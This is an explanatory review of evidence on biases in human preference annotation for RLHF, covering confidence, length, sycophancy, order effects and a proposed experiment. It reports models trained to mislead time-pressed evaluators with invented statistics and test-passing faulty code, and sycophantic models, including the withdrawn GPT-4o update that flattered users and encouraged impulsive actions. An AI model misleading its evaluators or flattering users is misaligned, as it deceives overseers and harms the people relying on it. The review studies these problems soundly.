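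For preference annotation, the result matters mainly when people see an AI judge's verdict before choosing. Suppose annotators agree with the judge on 65% of comparisons when working alone, but on 85% when they see its verdict first. A developer who tests the judge against the second set of labels will overestimate its agreement with independent human judgment by 20 percentage points. We can learn little from this experiment about the choices of annotators who see only the two answers, because they have no verdict to follow.

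### Wrong answers under time pressure

Research on persuasion suggests that people with little time rely on how convincing an answer looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. They compared the same model before and after RLHF on reading questions and programming problems.

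For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each item. They saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), so they could skim or search for a detail but not read the whole passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases, and they also earned more for a correct judgment.

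Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer on the questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
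|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models' RLHF training, these freelancers accepted more of the wrong answers to the reading questions than they would have by tossing a coin, which would accept about half. The models' answers had hardly become more accurate, but people approved of them more often. Most evaluators made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

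The evaluators put in no less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model argued more consistently and supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. Pay for accuracy didn't prevent the evaluators' mistakes, but the experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether pay reduced them.

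Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup produced much of the original paper's result. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information it needed for about 87% of questions. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

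Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and several other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern, in which the model earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate, disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern still didn't return, so the shortened passages can't be the whole explanation. The researchers tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with people.

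Their criticism is strong evidence against assuming that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but it has less effect on what the experiment shows about evaluators. People saw wrong answers to the same questions from two versions of a model and accepted those from the trained version much more often. Even if the training was unusual, the experiment still shows that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers when the arguments or programs look better.

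An annotator comparing two answers might do better than these evaluators. If the answers argue for different options, the stronger argument may help her see the weaknesses in the other. But two answers from the same model may contain the same mistake, leaving her no correct answer for comparison. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether a single answer was correct, so their results can't show how often a second answer would help.

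### Which effects carried over

Each experiment resembles preference annotation in some of the four respects that determine external validity, and none matches it in all of them.

| Experiment | People | Treatment | Outcome | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | Crowd workers, as on some projects | No match, since platforms don't swap answers | No match, since noticing a swap isn't a preference | Paid comparisons, but one answer disappears |
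| Assertive tone | Crowd workers, as on some projects | Model answers, but content changed along with tone | Matches projects that score answers, but not those that ask for a choice | Paid work with permission to look up facts |
| Suggested labels | Crowd workers, as on some projects | Matches only if annotators see an AI's verdict | Topic labels rather than preferences | Paid labelling with no certain right answer |
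| Convincing wrong answers | Freelancers and students with relevant skills | Model answers, partly from unusual training | Correct or incorrect rather than better or worse | Short time limits and pay for accuracy |

Three effects were in the predicted direction. People missed more errors in assertive answers, moved toward an AI's suggestions, and accepted wrong answers more often when the arguments for them were better. The first finding is the most useful for preference annotation, because every answer has a tone, but only some annotators see an AI's suggestions. But developers can't conclude that confident wording alone makes annotators prefer an answer, because no experiment here changed the wording without also changing the facts.

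Effect sizes can be compared directly only for choice blindness, because Wu measured how often people missed a swap, as Johansson and colleagues had. The rates were almost the same, but they don't predict any annotation error. The annotation experiments on tone and suggestions measured different outcomes from the laboratory experiments, so their effect sizes can't be compared.

These experiments didn't test egocentric discounting, because nobody wrote their own answer before judging the model's. They also didn't test the illusory truth effect, because the researchers didn't vary how often people had seen a claim. Nobody in the experiments experienced the consequences of a bad choice.

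## Evidence from preference datasets and deployed systems

Researchers can also study choices that annotators have already made. Public datasets contain many thousands of comparisons, and anyone can check whether the preferred answers are longer or more agreeable than the rejected ones. These annotators were doing the task developers care about, so applying a pattern in their choices to that task requires fewer assumptions than applying a result from an experiment with coins in a jar.

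The cause of the pattern is harder to identify. Nobody assigned length or tone at random, and the longer of two answers usually contains more detail. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, annotators may like length itself or the content that made the answer longer, such as an extra warning. More data would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not separate these explanations. Deployed chatbots pose a similar problem, because companies often change several things in one update.

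### Longer answers

Reward models often score longer answers higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) shows a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers for a reward model trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. But a reward model can exaggerate a pattern in its training data, so the labels are a better guide to what annotators preferred.

In the labels, the difference can look tiny. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, winning answers averaged 956 characters and losing ones 940, a gap of about three words. Even so, annotators may have had a real preference. If the two answers in every pair differ by $g$ characters, and the longer one wins a share $p$ of the time, winners are longer on average by

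$$(2p - 1)\,g$$

characters. With a typical gap of 300 characters, a difference of 16 would mean that the longer answer wins about 53% of the time, which is a lean that a reward model can learn from enough comparisons.

The preference for longer answers also seems to depend on how much longer the answer is. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, AI judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when it had 40 to 100 extra words, and people favoured length slightly more than the AI judges did. The preference weakened beyond 100 extra words, perhaps because very long answers contained gibberish. *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese, found that annotators had a weak tendency to favour the longer answer when the gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

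A reversal like this can hide a preference in the averages. Suppose nine pairs in ten differ by 10 words, and the longer answer wins 60% of them. The remaining pairs differ by 90 words, and the longer answer wins only 40%. The average difference between winners and losers is then

$$0.9 \times 10 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 90 \times 0.2 = 0$$

words, even though annotators favoured length in most comparisons.

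Bansal and colleagues found no effect of length. Winning and losing answers both averaged 49.5 words in their human rankings. Length didn't predict scores either, as answers that workers scored 2 out of 7 averaged 45 words and those they scored 7 averaged 48, with no steady rise in between. This is most likely because the answers didn't differ much in length. They all came from one small model with a limit of 128 tokens (roughly 95 words), so few pairs could have had the length gaps at which *PARIKSHA* found the clearest preference. The workers' judgments were also noisy, which would shrink any effect. Bansal and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean people are indifferent to length in general.

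### Correcting for length

An analyst can try to separate length from quality by giving each its own term in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (q_A - q_B) + \beta\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $q$ is an answer's quality, $\ell$ is its length and $\beta$ is the bonus for each extra unit of length. She estimates $\beta$ from the comparisons and then leaves out the length term when she scores answers. Other methods compare only answers of similar length, or subtract points for every extra word during training.

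All of these methods depend on deciding which words are padding. In the tablets example, Answer A is better partly because it includes a sentence that suggests asking a pharmacist. If the analyst has no separate measure of quality, the model may attribute that sentence's benefit to length, and the correction will then penalise good advice. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since thorough explanations are naturally longer and some users ask for detail.

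Correcting for length can also create a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model that subtracted either 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training did not change its confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these effects. Hedges take up words, so dropping them may have been an easy way to shorten answers.

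Developers can easily miss this kind of side effect because they usually test a corrected reward model on existing answers, but training then produces new answers with a different mix of length, tone and accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on such corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature, though some of the corrections may have worked.

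How reliably an analysis can estimate the effect of length on annotators' preferences depends on which other features it includes. An analysis that leaves out confidence may attribute annotators' liking for a confident tone to length, and one that leaves out length may do the reverse.

### Answers that agree with the reader

A model is sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined whether this behavior originates in preference data. They had GPT-4 label about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset for how the two answers differed on features such as friendliness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They used these labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Agreement with the user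 was one of the best predictors, even after they accounted for the other features.

This is good evidence that people favour answers that agree with *them*. Crowd workers produced that dataset by chatting with a model and choosing between two replies to their own messages, so when a reply matched the user's views, those views were usually the annotator's own. It is much weaker evidence of how a contractor judges an answer to a stranger. GPT-4 may also have missed some errors, so part of the apparent effect of agreement could come from truthfulness or some other quality.

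Whether training strengthens this lean depends on the answers the model already tends to write. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a mathematical analysis by Shapira and coauthors. It shows that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more agreeable if its agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers. Training can therefore leave a model no more sycophantic even when annotators like agreement, if its agreeing answers are bad enough in other ways.

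Experiments with users can test whether an AI's agreement causes people to rate it more highly. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two, with 1,604 participants in total (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, participants imagined a conflict with someone and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that took their side or one that didn't. Participants whose AI took their side rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

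So the people whom the bad advice might harm still gave it better ratings. One reason is that they rated the AI before they could find out how the other person would react. Likewise, the patient who reads Answer B may give it a thumbs-up at eight in the evening and feel faint at midnight, and the developer keeps only the thumbs-up. The consequences of a bad answer can correct a person's rating only if she gives it after they occur or expects them when she reads the answer.

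A contractor who rates an answer written for someone else doesn't have her own self-image at stake. She may notice flattery that the user enjoys, and she has instructions to look for errors. But when the user describes a quarrel, she often reads only the user's side, and if she is told to judge how helpful the user would find the answer, she may rate agreement highly because she expects the user to like it. The evidence from users therefore supports a clear prediction for people who rate replies to their own messages, but a much weaker one for contractors.

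### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

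OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to user ratings. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This account matches the experiments with users and concerns a deployed product with hundreds of millions of users.

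This is still one company's account of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several of these changes might have contributed. It did not publish a comparison of the same model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so the size of the signal's effect is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. The testers' unease suggests that people whose job is to evaluate a model can notice flattery that its users reward. But these were a few experienced staff judging the model as a whole, and a contractor with five minutes per comparison might not notice it.

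### Annotators who contradict themselves

Length and agreement bias annotators in a particular direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether annotators have preferences at all. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question twice, about two years apart. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion and answered because someone had asked. An annotator who has to choose between two bland greetings may likewise have no preference.

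The strongest claim in the paper concerns the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For every annotator and theme with at least five ratings, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings picked at random}}$$

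A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and asked what would happen without the less consistent half.

They write in the abstract that this changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. The second figure is probably too high, because in the results section 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equally large and rated the same prompts, the overall mean lies midway between them, so removing one half moves it by about 6.6 points.

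The first figure is also hard to reproduce. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the draws came only from the consistent half and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 17 are about 11% of PluriHarms's 150 prompts. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but only the 17 reflect the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

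Removing the consistent half also changed verdicts, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the people removed were wrong. Many of these prompts are close calls, because PluriHarms was designed to include prompts that people disagree about. If 55% of annotators would call a prompt harmful, two random panels of five reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. The simulation averaged out this variation over many panels, but a developer with a small budget gets only one panel.

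The biggest problem may be the measure. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 counts as consistent. Each theme also contains both mild and serious requests, so someone who distinguishes them will have a higher ratio, and seem less consistent, than someone who reacts only to the topic and rates every question about self-harm at 90. Ghafouri and colleagues take the link between consistency and higher ratings as a sign that unstable judgments are biased toward permissiveness. It could equally mean that some annotators read the prompts more closely than others.

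Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence from pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. The same annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The table shows how much this agreement varied.

| What both prompts asked about | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
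|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How security researchers find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Annotators were more consistent when the answer was obvious. In the reactor pair, one version asked how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The average also moved by 15 points between the two versions, so annotators weren't just answering at random. Some may have read the second version as a request from an engineer with bad judgment rather than from a saboteur. If so, they were responding to a difference in meaning that the researchers had treated as only a difference in wording.

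The researchers also sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 showed no preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, 4 came from misreading or confusion, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled view. They relied mainly on the content of the exchange and assumed, for example, that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting. Because the researchers chose only cases with inconsistent scores, the sample can't show how common missing preferences are.

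An annotator can score answers inconsistently and still have a preference between them. She might give Answer A 80 and Answer B 45 one week, then 55 and 30 the next. Both scores fall, but she prefers A both times. Similarly, when people compare answers directly, Ghafouri and colleagues regard someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use for training.

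A single round of picks often can't distinguish a weak preference from carelessness. Cai and Li model the probability that a user picks the answer from model A as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is how attentive she is, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick A. A careful user with a mild preference ($\eta = 1$, $\mu = 0.6$) picks A 60% of the time. So does a user who would always prefer A but pays attention only a fifth of the time ($\eta = 0.2$, $\mu = 1$). To tell them apart, a developer needs information from outside the picks, such as experts' judgments of how much better A is.

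Screening out inconsistent people in advance is unlikely to work. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in Ghafouri and colleagues' ratio, and they still found contradictions among people who had passed attention checks.

### From the first item to the last

An annotator's judgment can also change during a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2024) reused the tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on screen design. Workers were less likely to label a tweet as hate speech or as offensive when it came later in their batch of up to 50.

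Workers may have answered "yes" less often as the batch went on because they became tired, grew used to ugly language, or compared each tweet with worse ones they had just read. They may also have learned how to apply the definitions, in which case the later labels would be better. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents sometimes give wrong answers to finish sooner. The falling rate of "yes" fits all of these explanations, and distinguishing between them would require placing tweets with known labels at different positions in the batch.

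The order of questions also affects labels. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when they were asked about offensive language first. By contrast, the human annotators in *Cheems* had no clear preference for the first or second answer in a pair, while GPT-4o tended to pick the second.

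In the data behind *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people got faster with practice over roughly the first 25 tweets. The researchers discarded everything after the fiftieth tweet because they saw possible signs of fatigue. If Beck's workers learned at a similar rate, they could have still been learning for half of their batch, so practice and fatigue are both plausible there.

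Some crowd workers describe fatigue and changing moods. One worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that, depending on the day, irritation at how sensitive people are might lead them to choose the label "non-hate speech". Another had to walk away from the computer every half hour or so when labelling hate speech, but not during other tasks. These accounts suggest what to measure, but they don't show how many labels change. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* repeated a hate-speech task over time and found that people agreed with their own earlier labels less than annotation projects usually assume. Low agreement alone doesn't show that labels drift in one direction, since random changes in both directions would also produce it.

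Most of this evidence comes from labelling one tweet at a time. Comparing two answers offers some protection against these effects, because the annotator reads both in the same state. If she has grown used to rude language by her two-hundredth item, she will be more tolerant of rudeness in both answers. Her pick changes only if one answer is ruder than the other, or if tiredness makes her rely more on something that differs between them, such as length. A developer can also shuffle the order for each annotator so that the same prompts don't always come late in the session, but this won't remove a habit that every tired annotator shares.

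### Changes in a rater's state over weeks

Contractors may grade answers for months, and an experiment with a few dozen tweets can't show how that affects their judgment. Outsiders can rarely study this effect because public datasets don't reliably identify who made each judgment, and usually lack records of workload, breaks and what else the person had been reading.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one version of this problem. They suspect that long exposure to distressing material, together with low pay and high quotas, could make annotators favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a fraction $f$ of comparisons comes from annotators under strain, and strain makes them more likely to pick the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall chance of picking it rises by $f\delta$. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes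 53% to 47%, and the reward model scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher.

Training can turn that small bonus into a larger change in what the model writes. In the idealised version of RLHF that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a bonus of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the comforting answer, relative to the other one, by

$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. With a bonus of 0.12 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the odds rise more than threefold.

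Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent people. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tested the framework on real annotators. Their evidence that strain is common comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their planned pilot wouldn't involve annotators either. It would measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model, using 200 prompts and five answers to each. The preference labels used to train that model came partly from GPT-4o, so even a clear difference between the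 versions wouldn't show that strain had changed anyone's judgment.

The framework includes one prediction about annotators themselves, that their preference for unconditional validation rises with the time they have spent reading distressing content. Testing this would require each annotator's ratings over time and a record of what they had read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe such data as proprietary.

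## Which effects to retest first, and how

Retesting every laboratory effect on annotators would cost too much, and some retests, such as one of Gino's finding about paid advice, would tell a developer little even if they went perfectly. An effect deserves an early retest if it meets four criteria:

- Researchers have replicated it in the laboratory.
- Its cause could also operate while someone compares or scores a model's answers.
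- Theory doesn't settle its direction or size in annotation.
- If annotators shared the bias, it would change the trained model.

The table ranks eight effects by these criteria. The ranks are judgments, because nobody has compared the sizes of these effects in annotators' choices. Ranking mainly by the strength of the laboratory evidence would put repetition first.

| Rank and effect | Replicated in the laboratory? | Could it operate in annotation? | Still uncertain there? | Would it change the model? | Reason for the rank |
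|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence | Yes, for advisors and witnesses | Whenever two answers differ in tone | Size, and direction when annotators find errors | Yes, toward sounding certain | Common, cheap to test, and nobody has isolated tone |
| 2. Agreement with the reader | Yes, for flattery | Directly for users, indirectly for contractors | Direction for contractors | Yes, toward sycophancy | Serious harm, but many prompts contain no opinion to agree with |
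| 3. Length | Partly | In almost every pair | Direction when the gap is large | Yes, toward longer answers | Developers can estimate some of it from data they already have |
| 4. Repetition | Very well | When only one answer contains a familiar claim | Size, since judging truth weakens it | Yes, toward the model's habitual claims | Strong evidence, but a full test takes weeks |
| 5. Response form | Yes | On every project | Direction and size | Yes, but not toward one known feature | Researchers can add it to any other test |
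| 6. Egocentric discounting | Very well for estimates, less so for choices | When annotators have their own answer | Size | Mainly if many share a mistake | Many annotators never form an answer first |
| 7. Advisor-quality labels | Yes | Rarely, since both answers usually come from one model | Mostly size | Slightly, toward claims of expertise | Few pairs give the effect a chance |
| 8. Anchoring | Yes | When annotators see an earlier score or an AI's verdict | Mostly size | Yes, toward the AI's verdicts | A developer can prevent it by hiding the verdict |

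The effect of a confident tone on ratings comes first, partly because some writers already treat it as settled. *The Polite Liar* (2025) states that preference data reward confidence and penalise restraint, and that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. That may be true, but none of the annotator experiments described earlier changed the tone while keeping the facts the same.

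### Equal answers in two tones

Suppose two answers both tell the patient not to double the dose, but one also suggests setting an alarm and the other suggests using a pill box. Experts check that the two are equally accurate. The researcher writes each answer in a certain tone ("Don't take two tonight") and a hedged tone ("It's probably best not to take two tonight"). Half the annotators see the alarm answer in the certain tone and the pill-box answer in the hedged tone, and the other half see the reverse.

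This swap cancels the effect of content on the average. If 60% of annotators prefer the alarm answer whatever its tone, the certain answer wins 60% of the time in one half and 40% in the other, or 50% overall. An average above 50% means the rewriting made a difference. The swap works best with close pairs, because tone can hardly change a choice when one answer is much more useful.

The researcher also has to match the two versions in length and show that they differ mainly in certainty. A separate group can check the tone, as in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of text they rewrite. Its participants, recruited on Prolific, rated on a five-point scale which of two texts making the same claim was more confident. Each participant had to match the majority on at least four of five screening examples, then judged 20 pairs, with the order and sides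 randomised. The researcher should also ask which version seems warmer, more expert and easier to read.

Annotators can have good reason to prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Experts agree that the patient shouldn't double the dose, so a hedged answer understates what they know, and an annotator could reasonably mark it down. Half the pairs should therefore contain the same factual error in both answers, because confidence makes bad advice more misleading. If annotators favour the confident answer just as much in these pairs, they are probably responding to tone without noticing the errors.

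The participants should be working annotators, and the researcher needs an employer's or vendor's records to confirm this. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes *Bias in the Loop*, describes a screening survey for a task open only to parents of autistic children. About twice as many crowd workers said they were such parents when the task required it as when it didn't.

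### Pay, first answers and long sessions

Workers on a platform that pays for accuracy would differ in many other ways from workers on one that doesn't, so comparing the two platforms wouldn't isolate the effect of pay. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run policy experiments, explains that assigning a condition like pay at random, independently of the main treatment, avoids this problem. The proposed experiment assigns three conditions this way: performance pay, whether raters write an answer first, and where a comparison appears in the session.

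All annotators receive a flat fee, and half can also earn a bonus for accuracy. Since neither answer in a test pair is more accurate, the bonus has to depend on gold questions, which have known correct answers, mixed in with the test pairs. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, since annotators may find ways around a smaller set. In half of these questions, the answer that sounds certain should be wrong, so that choosing by tone doesn't earn the bonus. Because a bonus worth about 4% of pay produced a null result, this one should be large, perhaps half the flat fee.

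Half of each pay group writes a one-sentence answer to every prompt before seeing the model's answers. The other half writes a one-sentence summary of the prompt, so that both halves spend similar time on it. If people rely on tone mainly when they have no view of their own, writing an answer first should weaken the preference for answers that sound certain. The researcher can also use the written answers to test egocentric discounting, by checking whether annotators choose the model's answer closer to their own.

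Each annotator makes 100 comparisons, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Fifty are test pairs, with 25 early in the session and 25 late, and 30 are gold questions. The other 20 are ten ordinary comparisons that each appear twice. A computer randomly chooses which test pairs come early, because neighbouring items can affect each other. Beck reports preliminary evidence that a tweet seems less hateful when it follows a more hateful one.

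Five hours is long enough to show tiredness but not the effect of months of grading. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists as an open question how repeatedly labelling preference data changes a person's preferences. To answer it, a company would have to bring the same annotators back over several months.

### How many comparisons the experiment needs

Beck recommends calculating the sample size in advance rather than collecting data until the results stop improving or the money runs out. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a preference for certainty of 55%, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. If every comparison were independent, she would need

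$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power.

If the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between picks by the same annotator, is 0.05, the researcher has to multiply her sample by the design effect:

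$$1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.05 = 3.45$$

She therefore needs about 2,700 test comparisons, or 50 from each of 54 annotators. If the correlation is 0.10, she needs about 4,600 from 92 annotators, so she should estimate the correlation in a pilot first. Giving each annotator more work barely helps, because with 200 test comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, she would still need 43 annotators.

These numbers are enough to detect a preference for certainty, but not to find out whether pay changes it. Suppose the bonus halves the bias, from 55% to 52.5%. Each pay group would need

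$$n_{\text{group}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.525 \times 0.475)}{(0.55 - 0.525)^2} \approx 6{,}230$$

independent comparisons. Multiplying by 3.45 gives about 21,500 per group, or 43,000 from 860 annotators in total. That is 16 times the original sample. Halving the difference multiplies the requirement by four, and comparing two measured groups, rather than one group with a known 50%, multiplies it by four again.

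The researcher has three ways to make the test more manageable. She could try to detect only complete removal of the bias, which would take about 10,800 comparisons from 215 annotators. She could give each person only ten test pairs. The design effect would then fall to 1.45, and she could detect a halving of the bias with about 18,000 comparisons, but she would have to recruit 1,800 people and give up the long session. Or she could have each annotator work both with and without the bonus, which would cancel out people's lasting habits, but Yin and coauthors found that people do worse after a bonus falls.

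The test of early and late comparisons already has this advantage, because everyone does both. If annotators drift in the same way, detecting a rise from 55% to 60% would take about 2,900 comparisons from 58 people. The test of writing an answer first can use the same 860 annotators as the test of pay, since the experiment crosses the two. Finding out whether pay works better for people who answer first would take about four times as many annotators if that difference were also 2.5 points, so the researcher should treat any such result as a lead for a later study.

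For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues collected just over 7,000 annotations from 410 people in their preregistered experiment. A university team could probably run the basic test of confidence, but the full test of pay would need a large grant or a company's help.

### Training a reward model on the picks

The picks show what annotators prefer, but a developer also needs to know what a reward model learns from them. If the model learns exactly a 55% preference for the certain tone, it should give that tone a bonus of about 0.20, as calculated earlier, but it may learn a different pattern. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that, during development, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models pick up irrelevant features, such as whether an answer was plain text. Annotators will often disagree about two equally good answers, so a reward model trained only on the test pairs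 might exaggerate the importance of tone.

The researcher should therefore mix the test pairs into a larger set of ordinary comparisons, in a realistic proportion. She trains one reward model on the picks of annotators who could earn the bonus and another on the picks of those who couldn't, with everything else the same. Then she has both models score new answers, each written in a confident version and a hedged one. For each model, the average difference between the two versions' scores measures how much a confident tone raises the score. Repeating the training on different random subsets of annotators would show how much this difference depends on which annotators took part.

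The annotators who label the test data should be different people from those who supplied the training data. Beck describes research in which language models learned individual annotators' habits and, when the same people labelled the test data, looked more accurate than they were.

Simulations suggest that a shared bias can carry over into a trained model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, turned multiple-choice questions about known biases into pairs with one sound and one biased answer. They labelled the biased answer the winner three times out of four. Models trained on these labels in the standard way tended to favour biased answers.

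Horter and colleagues then reduced this by giving less weight to suspicious picks. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a pick reflects a bias, and the training gives the pick a rationality value of

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a pick with a 20% chance of being biased gets a value of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The trained models chose the sound answer more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

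The researchers chose the three-to-one ratio themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how often annotators make biased picks. The method also needs examples with known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 per bias to identify where the language model's verdicts were systematically backwards and had to be reversed. Data from the proposed experiment could provide a realistic rate of biased picks and a harder test, since the language model would have to distinguish a reasonable preference for clarity from a habit of trusting certainty.

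### Repeats, rewording and randomised order

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators have stable preferences by repeating some items, rewording others and changing the order of the answers. They accept that checking everything would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeats is informative.

Repeats are the most practical way to measure carelessness. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model the chance that an annotator gives the same verdict twice as

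$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\eta$ is the share of comparisons she judges carefully and $\delta$ allows for some inconsistency even then. With $\delta$ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with herself 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 86% of the time. It would take about 65 repeats to tell them apart reliably. Liu and colleagues estimate that checks by experts would take 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. The ten repeats in the proposed experiment are too few to judge one person, but 54 annotators would provide 540, enough for a good estimate of the group's consistency.

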